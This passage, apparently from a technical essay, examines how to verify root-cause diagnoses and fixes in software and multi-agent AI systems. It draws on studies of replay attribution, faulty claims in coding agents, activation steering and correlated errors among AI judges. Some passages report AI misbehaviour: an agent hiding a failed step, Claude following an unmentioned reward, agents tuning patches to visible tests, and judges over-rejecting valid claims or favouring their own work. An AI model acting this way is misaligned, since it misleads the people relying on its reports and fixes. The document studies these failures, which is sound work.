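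One run contained four attempts to find a picture in an online archive. In the first, WebSurfer scrolled through the archive and didn't reach the right entry. In the second, the orchestrator told WebSurfer to click on a year selector that didn't exist, and WebSurfer clicked on something unrelated without reporting the problem. A label has to name one agent and one step, but either a better search in the first attempt or a better instruction in the second might have saved the task. In a replay of the first attempt, an instruction to search by date and keyword led to the correct answer, but this doesn't show that repairing the second attempt would have failed.

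GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the cases the researchers considered clear, but in only 7% of the doubtful ones. Low scores on such benchmarks may therefore partly reflect bad labels. However, the researchers noticed the problem while comparing the labels with the models' answers, so they may have been more likely to doubt a label when the models disagreed with it.

Different definitions of the cause can also select different steps in the same run. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the earliest step whose correction would have been enough for success, while *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the point at which failure became inevitable. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 10 and a fact-checking agent accepts it at step 12. *AgenTracer*'s definition selects step 10, because correcting the invented fact would have been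 enough, but the other definition selects step 12, because the fact-checking agent could still have saved the run until then. Replaying the run can't settle which step is the cause, since either correction would work.

This may be one reason replay improved diagnostic accuracy so little in Chen and colleagues' experiments. An AI given the complete records of 220 failures named the labelled step in 30.3% of them, and in 33.3% when it could also rerun the system to test its candidates. Replay can show that correcting a step would have worked, but not which of several such steps the labellers would choose. The AI also tested only steps it had already picked out from the record.

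The result also depends on the choice of edit. To create labels automatically, Zhang and colleagues had an AI correct the first step of a failed run and replay the run, then do the same with the second step, and so on until a replay succeeded. The AI knew the correct solution but was not supposed to give all of it away in its corrections. A helpful enough hint at the first step might rescue a run even if that step was reasonable. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, accordingly describe the effects they measure as relative to the chosen intervention.

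They also point out that a complete search would take many replays. A run with 200 events, three kinds of edit and three repeats of each would need 1,800. Their remedy is a small model that predicts from the log which events are worth replaying. These predictions only guide the search, and someone still has to run the replays to test them.

So calling something "the root cause" combines a factual claim with a choice. The claim is that changing it would have prevented the failure, which an intervention can test. Several things may pass that test, and someone must choose which of them ought to be repaired. For `find`, that depends on whether a function like `get_comp_type` should be allowed to move its caller's pointer. For the two agents, it depends on whose job it was to catch an invented fact. Experiments can't settle such questions, though a specification may. An engineer can therefore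 accept that an AI has found *a* cause while disagreeing about where to make the repair.

### Why checking every statement is a weak test

A checker might try to avoid experiments by confirming that each statement an AI wrote is true. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence on how well this would work. It covers 400 runs, in which four AI models each attempted 100 programming tasks and wrote out their reasoning. An AI extracted every claim in that reasoning that somebody could check against the task, the original code or the documentation of the software it used, and found about 191 claims per run.

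A second AI, which could read and run the original code, judged 11.2% of the claims false. People checked 896 of these verdicts and agreed with 86.3%, so the researchers estimate that at least 9.6% of all the claims were faulty. This is a minimum because nobody checked the claims the AI had accepted. Most of the errors were hard to spot by looking up names. In a sample of the faulty claims, only 11.3% referred to something wrong or nonexistent, while most misdescribed how real code behaves or what the task required.

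Faulty claims appeared in 205 of the 212 runs that solved their task (96.7%) and in 186 of the 188 that didn't (98.9%), so a checker who rejected any run with a faulty claim would have rejected nearly all of them. Counting the faulty claims helps only a little. Failed runs averaged 25.2 and successful ones 17.9, mostly because failed runs contained more claims of every kind.

Many faulty claims did no harm because the agent later discovered the mistake. One model assumed that a library would treat version 5.4 as equal to 5.4.0, but corrected the assumption after running a check that failed. Other faulty claims did no harm because they were about code that the final patch didn't use.

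The researchers traced 127 of the 188 wrong patches to at least one faulty claim. In one task, the agent had to stop ordinary users of a forum from creating reserved tags. It considered whether capital letters mattered and settled on "Probably exact". But the forum converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag `locked` by typing `LOCKED`. Only about one in 26 faulty claims in failed runs directly caused a defect, so a complete list of errors would make the harmful ones hard to find.

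To test which claims mattered, the researchers replayed each failed run from the moment before the agent submitted its patch. They sent the agent a message correcting one claim and let it revise its work. The agent fixed the linked defect in 162 of 182 replays (89.0%), usually with a small edit. Only 21 of the 182 replays (11.5%) solved the whole task, because other defects remained or the tests didn't cover the repaired behaviour.

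Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the faulty claims caused the defects. It is good evidence that the defect and the claim concern the same point, but weaker evidence that the mistaken belief produced the defect, since telling an agent how the code really works would also help it fix an error made through carelessness. Replaying the run from the moment of the claim would test this more directly, but the researchers decided against it because the new patch might differ too much from the old one to compare.

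Checking every statement would also miss defects that never appear in the reasoning. In 61 of the wrong patches, the researchers found no faulty claim directly linked to a defect. In one of these, the agent wrote out the changes for a new file by hand and declared 77 lines when there were 81, so the submitted file lost its end.

These agents were writing patches, but long diagnoses probably have the same weakness. A checker with limited time should first identify the few claims the diagnosis depends on, by asking whether the conclusion would still hold if each claim were false. A wrong date in the background may not matter, but a false claim about what happens at step 3 of the causal path invalidates the diagnosis.

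### How an intervention can mislead

The most common problem in the DoVer experiments was that the agents didn't carry out the change. The same thing happens in ordinary software when an engineer edits a setting that the program reads only at startup. The symptom persists, so the engineer rejects a correct diagnosis. To avoid this, the engineer needs separate evidence that the change took effect, such as a log entry showing the new value. In DoVer, this evidence was an AI's judgment, which could be wrong.

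An intervention may also change more than the engineer intended. Restarting the program to apply the new setting also clears its memory and reopens its connections, so the symptom may disappear even if the setting had nothing to do with it. A second restart with the old setting would reveal this. The edit in the inconclusive DoVer case had a similar flaw. The AI had blamed the orchestrator for never setting WebSurfer to work, but the edit both set WebSurfer to work and told it how to search, so even a success would not have shown which change had helped.

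A change can remove a symptom without fixing its cause, as more servers might have done in Palcuie's incident. Checking the steps between the cause and the symptom can reveal this. Restoring the lost store should reduce both the errors and the amount of text the service has to reprocess, whereas adding servers could reduce only the errors. A written prediction is therefore more useful if it covers every step from the cause to the symptom.

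Finally, removing a real cause may not remove the symptom, because a second fault can produce it alone, as with the expired password and the missing configuration file. If the symptom persists, removing the first fault was not enough, but that fault may still be harmful. The engineer can also add the suspected fault to a healthy copy of the system. If the symptom appears, the fault is enough to cause it in that copy. Zhang and colleagues created some of their labelled failures this way, by corrupting one step of a successful run and keeping the result if the task then failed. Adding a fault shows only that it can cause the symptom, so the engineer still needs evidence that it was present in the original failure.

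### A mechanism inside a trained model

All of these problems recur when the claimed cause is inside an AI model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested several such claims about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one AI to describe the model's activations in words and another to turn the description back into activations. They then changed a few words in a description and converted both versions into activations, which gave them an edit they could apply to Claude while it was working.

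The researchers first tested whether Claude plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude normally finishes the couplet with "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and changed related words to match. About half the time, Claude then ended the couplet with a word such as "mouse" or "house". This supports the idea that Claude had planned the ending, but the edit might have worked simply by making the word "mouse" more likely.

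A second experiment avoided that problem. The researchers asked Claude for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The description of its activations did mention the reward, so the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" there. Claude then gave odd numbers more often. The edit contained no number, so it could not have worked just by making the words of the answer more likely.

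The researchers also compared this edit with a random change to the activations, which had less effect. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) likewise uses random changes of the same size as its edit, to check whether any disturbance that large would have the same effect. But this test is easy to pass, because a random change is very unlikely to resemble anything the model uses. *SteerCheck* (2026) recommends a harder comparison, with an edit rebuilt from the same examples after randomly swapping which example in each pair is labelled as showing the behaviour. This comparison is also imperfect, since the rebuilt edit can retain much of the original.

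Removing a suspected mechanism may leave the behaviour unchanged if a second fault is sufficient to produce it. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that switching off single features, meaning patterns of activation that seem to represent one concept, rarely changed behaviour known to be connected with them. Models often store the same information in several places. Adding a feature avoids this problem but can push the model into a state it would never normally reach. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that such an edit may also bypass the computation that normally produces the feature. Adding a feature can therefore show that a mechanism can produce a behaviour without showing that it did so in the case under investigation.

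The most useful example for diagnosis comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who started from a real symptom. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the question mentioned vodka and the answer came in Russian, so an obvious hypothesis was that the word "vodka" had triggered the switch. When the researchers replaced it with "champagne", Claude still answered in Russian, so the word was not necessary for the switch. The descriptions also showed Claude representing the user as a Russian speaker before the word appeared.

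This led the researchers to suspect the training data. If somebody had translated foreign questions into English but left the answers in the original language, Claude might have learned to guess a user's "real" language from faint clues. They searched the data and found examples of this kind. The discovery strongly supports the diagnosis, particularly because the researchers had described the faulty data before they found it. A direct test of the cause would be to retrain the model without those examples and see whether it still changed language, but that takes far more computation than replacing one word in a question.

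## Fixing the fault and testing again

Retraining a model to test one diagnosis is expensive, but most software is easy to change and rerun. Investigations therefore tend to end when somebody applies the suggested fix and the failing test passes. People conclude from the passing test that the diagnosis was right.

In this argument, a passing test shows that the fix is correct, and a correct fix shows that the diagnosis is correct. Either inference can be wrong. Suppose an AI believes that `get_comp_type` can't recognise minus signs, and rewrites the function from scratch. If the new version happens to leave the pointer in place, all three forms of `-mtime` will work. The fix is correct, but the false diagnosis will mislead anyone who later meets the same mistake in another function.

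### Why a passing test may prove little

Suppose a nightly job crashes because it runs out of memory. An AI blames a damaged input file and changes the job to skip it. The file was undamaged but very large, so without it the job has enough memory to finish. The engineer sees a successful run and accepts the false diagnosis, but the job will crash again when the other files grow. The fix is a workaround, which avoids the conditions that trigger the failure but leaves the fault in place.

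Other fixes treat the symptom. An assertion is a line that stops a program if something that should always be true is false. Deleting it stops the crash, but the program carries on with bad data. A fix can also be partial, like the patch that repairs `-mtime -2` and leaves `-mtime +2` broken. Sometimes the fix does nothing, and the test passes because the failure is intermittent or an outside service recovered while the engineer was editing the code. A fix can also cure the symptom but break something the test doesn't cover, in which case the diagnosis may still be entirely right.

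A passing test supports a diagnosis only to the extent that it would probably have failed if the diagnosis were wrong. Narrow fixes therefore tend to give better evidence than broad ones. If adding one line to restore a pointer makes `find` work, few rival explanations would have predicted that result. But restarting every server fixes so many different faults that a recovery afterwards is weak evidence for any one of them.

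### 290 patches by practitioners

In the experiment by Böhme and colleagues, the 12 participants submitted 290 patches for the 27 bugs in `find` and in `grep`, a program that searches text. Of these, 282 (97%) passed the test. Two researchers spent about two days reviewing the patches together, and called one incorrect only if they could give a reason. They judged 182 (63%) correct, so at least 100 patches passed the test but were wrong.

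| What was wrong | Patches | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 60 | The patch broke something that used to work |
| Incomplete fix | 22 | The same bug still caused other failures |
| Symptom treated | 19 | The root cause remained, for example after the removal of an assertion |
| Incorrect workaround | 7 | The patch changed something it should have left alone, such as another project's library |

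Three in four of the 108 wrong patches were regressions or incomplete fixes, for which the researchers could write a test that exposed the problem. Exposing it can take just one more command. The three-file test for the incomplete `-mtime` patch uses only `-2`, and adding a command with `+2` would have revealed that half the fault was still there.

The other 26 patches are harder to catch by testing, because someone has to judge what the code is for. A program with its assertion removed may pass every test anyone thinks to run.

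The participants were much better at explaining the bugs than at repairing them. On average, about 85% of them gave essentially the same diagnosis for a given bug. If that shared diagnosis was usually right, many of the wrong patches must have come from people who had understood the fault. So a failed fix doesn't refute a diagnosis, and an engineer who dismisses an AI's explanation because its patch broke something may be rejecting a correct diagnosis.

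The participants worked on unfamiliar code, with a target of about 45 minutes per bug, so their error rate may be higher than that of developers who know their program well. It may be a better estimate for AI-built systems, where the person approving a fix may not know the code either.

### AI-written patches that pass their tests

Benchmarks for AI programmers usually count a patch as a success if it passes their tests. SWE-bench, which many AI developers use, gives an AI a real problem report from an open-source project and the code as it stood at the time, then runs tests from the project's developers on the AI's patch.

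METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked whether such patches would be good enough to use. For its *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems in three projects, along with 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They didn't know which patches were written by AI. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR adjusted its results for this strictness. After the adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would still not have been merged.

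Not all of these rejections mean the fault was still there. Maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but others only for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions. The AIs also had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer could have revised the patch after the first review. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is over a year old, and current models may do better.

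Stronger tests give more direct evidence of wrong behaviour. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes two audits that used them. The 2025 audit added tests to SWE-bench and found 345 patches that had wrongly counted as passing. The 2026 audit started from faulty patches and kept the tests that caught them. These tests rejected 19.71% of the patches that had previously passed, and the top score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

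Some errors got through because nobody had run the relevant tests. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), the benchmark ran only the test files that the original developers had modified for their own fix. A patch could therefore break behaviour covered by the project's other tests and still count as a success. An engineer can make the same mistake by rerunning only the test that failed.

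The test setup can also be at fault. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an early audit of automatic repairs to PHP, a programming language. The setup let the patched version of PHP help judge its own tests. A broken repair could therefore have helped approve itself, which is a small instance of the verification regress.

### Many attempts and one test

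An AI can try far more fixes than a person would, which makes a passing test less informative. Suppose it tries 100 patches, only one of which is correct, and each wrong patch has a 5% chance of passing the test. About five wrong patches will pass along with the correct one, so an engineer who picks one of the six at random has about a 17% chance of getting the correct patch.

Wu and colleagues cite an analysis of two older program-repair tools in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Letting the tools consider more kinds of patch could reduce the number of bugs they repaired correctly, because they were more likely to find a wrong patch that passed before they found the right one. Those ratios may not hold for current AI models, which propose much more sensible patches. But a model that keeps editing until the test passes still chooses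 a patch because it passes, whether or not it is correct.

People may not be good at choosing from the patches that remain. In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019) had 12 MIT doctoral students repair two bugs in C programs. Half received five patches for each bug, all of which passed the tests and one of which was correct. The instructions warned that passing patches could be wrong. The other half received only the location of the faulty line.

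The students with patches produced no more correct repairs than the comparison group and were no faster. In seven of their 12 submissions they used a supplied patch unchanged, and most of their choices were wrong. They also spent little time on patches that made large changes, although for one bug the correct patch removed a whole branch of the code. The experiment was small, and the comparison group had the advantage of knowing exactly where the fault was. Still, it gives little reason to expect people to reliably choose the right patch when tests have failed to identify it.

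### When a correct fix fails

Stricter tests reduce wrong approvals, but they can also reject good fixes. Böhme and colleagues found that 18 of the 27 bugs in their experiment had at least one correct repair that differed conceptually from the original developer's. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests from open-source projects can be too strict to allow such alternatives, because they were written to check one specific change.

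In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), two judges flagged benchmark tasks on which some reasonable, correct fix would fail the tests. On flagged tasks, 90% of 2,434 failing patches failed only the tests for the requested change and broke none of the existing behaviour that the benchmark checked. On tasks that neither judge flagged, 51% of 812 failing patches did the same. This difference is what one would expect if the tests were rejecting some good patches, though many of the patches on flagged tasks may have been wrong.

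By contrast, METR had maintainers look at failing patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. People had already screened that version of SWE-bench for unfair tests, so the two results are compatible. When a fix fails a test, an engineer should check whether the test requires more than the specification does before giving up on the diagnosis.

### How many clean runs are enough?

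Every bug in the Böhme experiment came with a test that failed because of it. But many real failures appear only occasionally, and for those failures one successful run after a fix is almost no evidence that the fix worked. If a fault shows in 2% of runs, a fix that does nothing will pass a single run 98% of the time.

Let p be the probability that the unfixed fault shows itself in one run. If the runs are independent of one another, the probability that n runs in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an unfixed fault to have had a 95% chance of showing itself, this probability must be at most 5%, which gives:

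n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a fault that shows in 2% of runs, the right-hand side is about 148.3, so the engineer needs 149 clean runs. A quick approximation is 3 divided by p. Rarer faults soon become expensive to rule out:

| Fault shows in | Clean runs needed | Time at one minute per run |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of runs | 149 | 2.5 hours |
| 0.1% of runs | 2,995 | 2 days |
| 0.01% of runs | 29,956 | 3 weeks |

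The 95% is the probability that 149 runs will expose a useless fix, not the probability that a fix works if it passes them. The latter also depends on how often such fixes work in general. If only 10 of every 100 fixes an AI proposes for such faults work, all 10 will pass 149 runs, but so will four or five of the 90 useless ones. About 31% of the fixes that pass will therefore be useless. If an AI tries 20 useless fixes on the same fault, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

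A fix that only makes the failure rarer is even harder to detect. If a fix reduced the failure rate from 2% to 0.5%, all 149 runs would still pass 47% of the time.

The engineer also has to know p. If the failure appeared twice in 100 runs, the observed rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 0.24%, and the engineer would then need about 1,250 clean runs. Measuring the failure rate accurately before changing anything is worthwhile because the faulty version may be hard to restore later.

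The best answer is often to make the failure more common. Suppose the diagnosis is that a program fails when two messages arrive in the wrong order. An engineer who can force that order might raise the failure rate from 2% to 50%, and five clean runs after the fix would then be enough. The increase would also be good evidence for the diagnosis, since it is what we would expect if the diagnosis were right. But a fix that passes under forced conditions still needs some ordinary runs, in case the original failures had another cause.

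### A July update and a November outage

The formula applies only if the fault has its usual chance to appear in each run. This assumption failed badly in Microsoft's outage of November 2026.

Large numbers of customers lost access to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, and to many related services for almost 24 hours from 12 November. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a latent defect in Windows, one that had been present without causing trouble. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) says the company's preliminary report traced it to a July update for the gateway servers, which pass users' requests to these services. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) describes that update as a fix.

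The update had passed tests under heavy load and then run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The defect made parts of Windows compete for a lock, which only one of them can hold at a time. This competition is worse on machines with more processor cores. The load tests had concentrated on machines with fewer cores, so repeating them might never have revealed the problem.

Then, while some gateway capacity was out of service and North American demand was at its peak, traffic from Microsoft Teams moved to the same gateways. When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to healthy servers, which failed in the same way. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

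Microsoft's explanation changed even after service had begun to return. On 13 November, it announced broad recovery and attributed the incident to "an earlier network capacity upgrade". Its preliminary report, two days later, named the July update and attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue the day before. The final report, of 20 November, attributed that missing capacity to planned maintenance. These accounts may be partly compatible, but restoring service clearly hadn't established the details of the cause.

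Engineers ended the outage with an update that returned the affected Windows code to its earlier state. The servers then recovered, which fits the diagnosis. But Microsoft was also restoring service gradually, which limited the load, so either change might have helped.

There is no evidence that AI caused this outage. Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* quotes Microsoft's statement that the incident was "not related to cyber or AI / agents". In that statement, Microsoft doesn't say who or what wrote the July code.

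AI played a larger part in another group of outages that month, though the evidence is second-hand. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked badly implemented security patches to outages at banks and at the US National Security Agency. AI tools had been finding security flaws faster than staff could safely patch them. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own employees on this work. It isn't clear who wrote the patches that failed, or how much the AI tools had recommended. If the account is right, correctly diagnosing each flaw was not enough, because a patch can close a security hole and still stop the system from working.

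### Removing the fix and restoring it

A stronger test than a single rerun treats the fix as something to switch on and off:

1. The engineer runs the test on the faulty version and sees it fail.
2. The engineer applies the fix, changes nothing else, and sees the failure stop.
3. The engineer removes the fix and sees the failure return.
4. The engineer restores the fix and sees the failure stop again.
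5. On both versions, the engineer tries other inputs that, according to the diagnosis, should have failed before the fix and should work after it.

Removing the fix is a good way to expose coincidences. If the program started working because an outside service recovered, it will keep working without the fix. Claude's diagnosis of the 44 skipped tests at Anthropic already had some evidence of this kind, because the tests stopped running after somebody turned a flag on and ran again after a colleague turned it off.

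With an intermittent fault, each of these steps takes many runs. A fault that shows in 2% of runs takes 50 runs on average to reappear after the fix is removed, and the engineer should allow for 149. The engineer can stop at the first recurrence of the original symptom, but steps 2 and 4 each need the full number of clean runs.

Running each test just once without the fix would catch many tests that pass whether or not the fix is there. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes by AI agents that were supposed to make slow programs faster. For 17 of 28 merged changes, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code, so a pass was no evidence that the change had helped. In a closely related group of 30 merged changes, nine brought no significant improvement or made things worse.

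The same idea works on parts of a fix. For *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), researchers took AI patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests, removed one edit at a time, and reran tests that the AI had used while working. If the tests still pass without an edit, that edit may have nothing to do with the fault. This is useful when a patch changes ten things and the diagnosis explains only one.

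Before removing any edits, the researchers reran the AI's own tests twice on 2,945 complete patches. The tests didn't pass consistently for 450 of them (15%). Without this baseline, the researchers might have blamed the removal of an edit for a failure that would have happened anyway.

The first four steps can't catch a partial fix if the test covers only the part that works. With the incomplete `find` patch, `-mtime -2` works when the patch is applied, fails when it is removed, and works again when it is restored. Deleting an assertion produces the same pattern, because the crash returns when the assertion is restored. The fifth step is needed to catch such fixes.

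The causal path suggests which inputs to try. For `find`, they include `-mtime +2` and any other option that reads its number through the same two calls. The best inputs are those for which rival diagnoses imply different results, as the correct diagnosis and the one about minus signs do for `+2`.

The AI that writes the fix shouldn't see these extra inputs in advance. Wu and colleagues distinguish checks that guided a repair from checks held back until the repair was finished. An AI that can see a check can adjust its patch until the check passes, so passing is weaker evidence that the patch works on other inputs. Someone other than that AI should also choose the inputs, since an AI's tests can reflect its assumptions.

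A fix can pass all five steps even when the explanation behind it is false. In Palcuie's incident, the errors might have fallen each time somebody added servers and returned each time somebody removed them. Extra servers would probably have helped at other busy times too. The mistaken diagnosis that demand had risen could therefore have passed all five steps.

The procedure also can't rule out faults that none of the inputs trigger, including new ones that the fix introduces. Some failures are too dangerous to bring back on purpose. No company would restore a defect that had cut off its customers' email just to confirm a diagnosis. Engineers can restore the defect in a separate copy of the system, but the copy may differ from the real one in a way that affects the result, as the machines in Microsoft's load tests did.

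## Several checkers in a row

A wrong diagnosis can pass any of the usual checks, including reproductions, interventions and fix-and-retest cycles. One response is to have a second checker, and perhaps a third, examine whatever the previous one accepts. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the checkers go wrong on the same cases.

### What each checker adds

Suppose 200 of 1,000 diagnoses are wrong, and a checker passes 10% of the wrong ones. One checker lets 20 wrong diagnoses through. If a second checker is equally good and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, it passes two of those 20. A third such checker would leave 0.2, or one for every 5,000 diagnoses.

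Independence is a strong assumption, because a wrong diagnosis that has fooled one checker is probably more convincing than most. Suppose each checker passes 10% of 200 wrong diagnoses. If their errors are independent, two wrong diagnoses get through both checkers. If the second checker instead passes 60% of the 20 that the first passed, 12 get through. The second checker may look just as good when tested alone, because it could pass only eight of the other 180 and still pass 10% overall. To learn how good the pair is, a company has to test both checkers on the same wrong diagnoses.

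Checkers also reject some correct diagnoses, and someone then has to reopen a finished investigation. The table assumes that each checker rejects 5% of the correct diagnoses it sees and that a diagnosis needs every checker's approval.

| Checkers | Wrong diagnoses accepted | Right diagnoses rejected | Share of accepted diagnoses that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 20% |
| One | 20 | 40 | 2.6% |
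| Two, independent | 2 | 78 | 0.3% |
| Two, the second passing 60% of the first one's mistakes | 12 | 78 | 1.6% |
| Three, independent | 0.2 | 114 | 0.03% |

The second checker rejects 38 more right diagnoses whether or not it is independent of the first. It also stops 18 wrong ones if it is independent, but only 8 if it isn't. Leaving aside the cost of running it, the dependent checker is worth adding only if accepting a wrong diagnosis does at least about five times as much harm as reopening a right one.

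A team could instead accept any diagnosis that two out of three checkers approve. If the checkers are independent, this would let through between five and six wrong diagnoses and reject about six right ones, far fewer than a chain would reject.

The assumed 5% may be optimistic. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and now old model, rejected 60% of the valid claims in one set of causal questions. At that rate, a single checker would reject 480 of the 800 right diagnoses. Telling the checker to be more careful may not help. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that more elaborate instructions can make AI reviewers criticise correct code more often.

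### Programs written separately

Engineers faced the problem of independence long before AI could write code. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification. All the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. The system should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a version they trusted.

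The programs were very reliable individually, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests, but this happened on 1,255. Some shared faults were mistakes in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled only one case. Copying is an unlikely explanation, because the students were told not to discuss the work and the shared faults appeared at both universities.

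Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They obtained 48 acceptable programs from five agent tools, many different models and three programming languages. Of these, 27 never failed. The others failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many contained the same mistake. The specification required the smallest circle that contains three points, but these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be a different circle. Using different tools and languages did little to prevent this mistake.

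Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 tests on average, and a group of three failed 131. More than half of the single programs' failures came from one very poor program, which two better ones can outvote. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three share, and the worst groups still failed 419 tests. Knight and Leveson had likewise concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

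### How often AI models make the same mistake

Two AI checkers may share training data, training methods and misleading evidence. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

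A panel of judges therefore contains fewer independent opinions than it has members. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ (0 if their errors are unrelated, 1 if they always err together), a common estimate of the number of independent votes is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The correlation among the models was 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if they were independent.

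People often disagree about such sentences, so some of these "errors" are debatable. But even where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models' votes were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent votes. Making the models reason step by step before answering increased the correlation. Adding judges of the same kind can't help much either, because at this correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent votes.

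Newer models are better judges but share more of their remaining mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two checkers each passed 10% of wrong diagnoses and their errors had the same correlation, the second would pass about 60% of the wrong diagnoses that the first had passed (0.1 + 0.56 × 0.9). The pessimistic row of the table is therefore realistic if checking diagnoses resembles this kind of judging.

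The true correlation may be somewhat lower, because good judges will all seem to err together when the benchmark marks the wrong answer as better. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mislabelled examples barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but those judges made many errors of their own. For judges that are right 92% of the time, a few bad labels could account for much of the shared error.

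### Do models favour their own work?

Several studies have reported that AI judges prefer their own answers. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added a missing comparison. They measured how often a judge voted for its own answer when it was the worse one, then replaced that answer with an equally bad one from another model and repeated the vote.

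About half of the earlier results lost their statistical significance. The judges had often chosen a bad answer because they were unsure about a hard question, whether or not they had written the answer themselves. Some preference for their own work remained. The models tested were mostly small or old.

A model that can't diagnose a failure itself is a poor judge of wrong diagnoses of it, and replacing the author's name on the diagnosis doesn't change that. Using a checker from another company may not avoid the problem either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

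### Making the checkers differ

A team can try to reduce shared mistakes by using a checker from another model family, hiding the diagnosing AI's reasoning from it, giving different evidence to the checker, having a checker argue for a rival cause, or adding a test that doesn't rely on an AI. Only the last two methods have been studied directly in diagnosis. The evidence on the others comes from related tasks, such as code review.

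In the most relevant experiment on model families, Song (2026, *When Does a Second Model Help?*) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by fresh copies of the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by another company's model raised this to 56.7%. But that was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so some or all of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

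Hiding the earlier reasoning made little difference in the same experiment. On a score that combines errors found with false alarms, reviewers in a new session reached 28.6% and reviewers in the original conversation reached 27.1%, a gap that could be due to chance. Hiding it may still help. In an earlier pilot that Song describes, later checkers who could see the previous conclusions simply confirmed them. Chang found that models often withdrew a correct rejection when a user challenged it, and telling a model that two earlier checkers have approved a diagnosis might have a similar effect.

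Different evidence should help when the original evidence is misleading. In Palcuie's incident, showing the same graphs to more AIs might not have helped, but data on the lost store could have. Kleene, a code-review system described in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026), varies the evidence and also hides earlier reasoning by starting its reviewers without the previous conversation. One kind of reviewer sees only the code, another consults outside sources, and a third reads the project's own rules. But Anthropic's back-test of two Claude models suggests that extra evidence is useful only to a checker that can interpret it.

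Of the possible checks, a non-AI test differs most from an AI's opinion, because its result doesn't depend on whether the explanation sounds convincing. The DoVer replays are an example of such a test in diagnosis, although they relied partly on AI judges. Adding an AI reviewer to a test may help little, as in the Google study of bug reproductions.

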